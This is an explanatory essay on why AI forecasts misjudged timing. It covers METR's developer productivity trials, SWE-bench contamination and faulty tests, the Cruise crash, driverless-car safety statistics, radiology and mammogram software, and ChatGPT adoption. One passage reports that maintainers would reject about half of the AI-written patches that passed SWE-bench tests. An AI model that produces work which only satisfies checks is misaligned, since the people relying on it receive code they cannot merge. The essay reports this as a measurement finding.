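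The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. On a task that would take an hour without AI, a typical developer would have expected to take 46 minutes with it, actually taken 71, and afterwards estimated 48. METR also asked machine learning experts for forecasts, and they predicted a saving of 38%. The sample was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. Developers on unfamiliar projects might have gained more from AI.

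METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and reported its problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, though both estimates were also compatible with a small slowdown. AI had improved enough in about a year to undermine the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped a lot on those tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger.

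Benchmark scores were also getting harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that developers had screened for fairness, had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. Bad tests may therefore account for much of the gap between 80.9% and a perfect score, while exposure to the problems in training may have inflated the score itself.

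Passing the tests was also too low a standard. A maintainer, who decides what goes into a project, may reject working code because it is hard to read, breaks something else or ignores the project's conventions. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

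In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark built around that standard. It grades a model's changes on whether a maintainer would merge them (accept them into the project). In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. FrontierCode and SWE-bench use different problems, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't measure the difference between passing tests and doing the job. But at that score, somebody still has to find the changes a maintainer would reject, which are about half of them.

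### Why the work took longer

Benchmarks contain mostly common cases, but some jobs depend on handling rare ones. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

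It takes an enormous amount of driving to show that such events are rare enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If $p$ is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

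$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p}$$

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so $n$ is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Four thousand taxis that each drove 100 miles a day would need less than two years. A company therefore learns about rare cases fastest after it has already put a large fleet on the road, which is one reason to expand slowly.

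Hospitals have a similar problem, because patients and equipment vary. Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one. In long programming tasks, small errors also compound from step to step.

Many jobs also include work that no benchmark covers. In a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors, among other things. If a task takes up a share $f$ of someone's time and AI makes it $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

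$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images ($f = 0.36$), even an AI that read every image instantly would let them do only 1.56 times as much work. Demand could absorb that increase. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, scans became faster, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. But one of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading them, the same AI could multiply output by ten. The 36% figure may therefore be less useful for predicting the next ten years than for explaining the last ten.

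Law and liability hold back systems that could work alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the American health programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mousa describes insurance contracts that do not cover diagnoses by software alone, including one with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers have a reason to exclude these diagnoses, because a fault in one program can harm thousands of patients before anyone notices.

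The law requires a radiologist's signature, but most workers have no such protection. Programmers, for example, could lose work to an AI that was no better at their job than today's models are at radiology. This complicates Gans's argument that other workers should feel safer because radiologists, whom he compares to a canary in a coal mine, still have jobs.

Institutions have also been too quick to trust good test results. Mousa recounts that the FDA approved software to help read mammograms in 1998, and Medicare began paying doctors extra to use it in 2001. By 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. The software had done well in trials, but in a study of 43 clinics, those that used it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In another experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found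 68%. When the software marked nothing, many doctors seem to have assumed that nothing was there. The software was much cruder than deep learning, but doctors could make the same mistake just as easily with a better model.

### Where adoption was faster than expected

Insiders have underestimated adoption too. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

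People could start using ChatGPT without a licence, new equipment or their employer's permission. They could usually ignore a bad answer, so it became popular while it was still unreliable. Adoption is therefore weak evidence that a system does a job well. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but volunteers who used the chatbots to assess a problem did worse than people who used Google, partly because of how they asked their questions.

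Companies have also almost completely automated some work in which a single mistake does them little harm. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

### Ability, timing or institutions

If institutions had been the main obstacle, forecasts should have come true wherever the rules were loose. Arizona imposed few restrictions on driverless cars, and Waymo still took years to expand beyond the Phoenix suburbs. A hospital without regulators or insurers would still need radiologists for the scans that no model reads well. Rules don't explain most of the delay in these cases, though they do explain why some capable systems, such as software that can recognise a normal mammogram, took so long to work alone.

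Amodei's forecast came closest, and it was about programming, which has almost no licensing rules. But programmers can also run AI-written code to see whether it works, and Anthropic both made the tool and was its keenest customer. We can't tell from one case which of these three factors mattered most.

Forecasters' most common mistake was to overestimate what systems could do. They were often right that a system could do the task in the test, but they treated that task as the whole job. They left out the blurred photograph, the pedestrian under the car and the maintainer who has to work with the code afterwards. These omissions made their predicted dates too early and caused most of the errors about timing. ChatGPT was an exception, because OpenAI's staff knew what it could do but misjudged how much people would want it.

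People who studied the job could avoid this error at the time. Gans and two other economists discussed Hinton's advice in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They found his prediction about diagnosis compelling, but they also looked at what radiologists do. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and deciding when to overrule the machine, and eight years later people still do all five.
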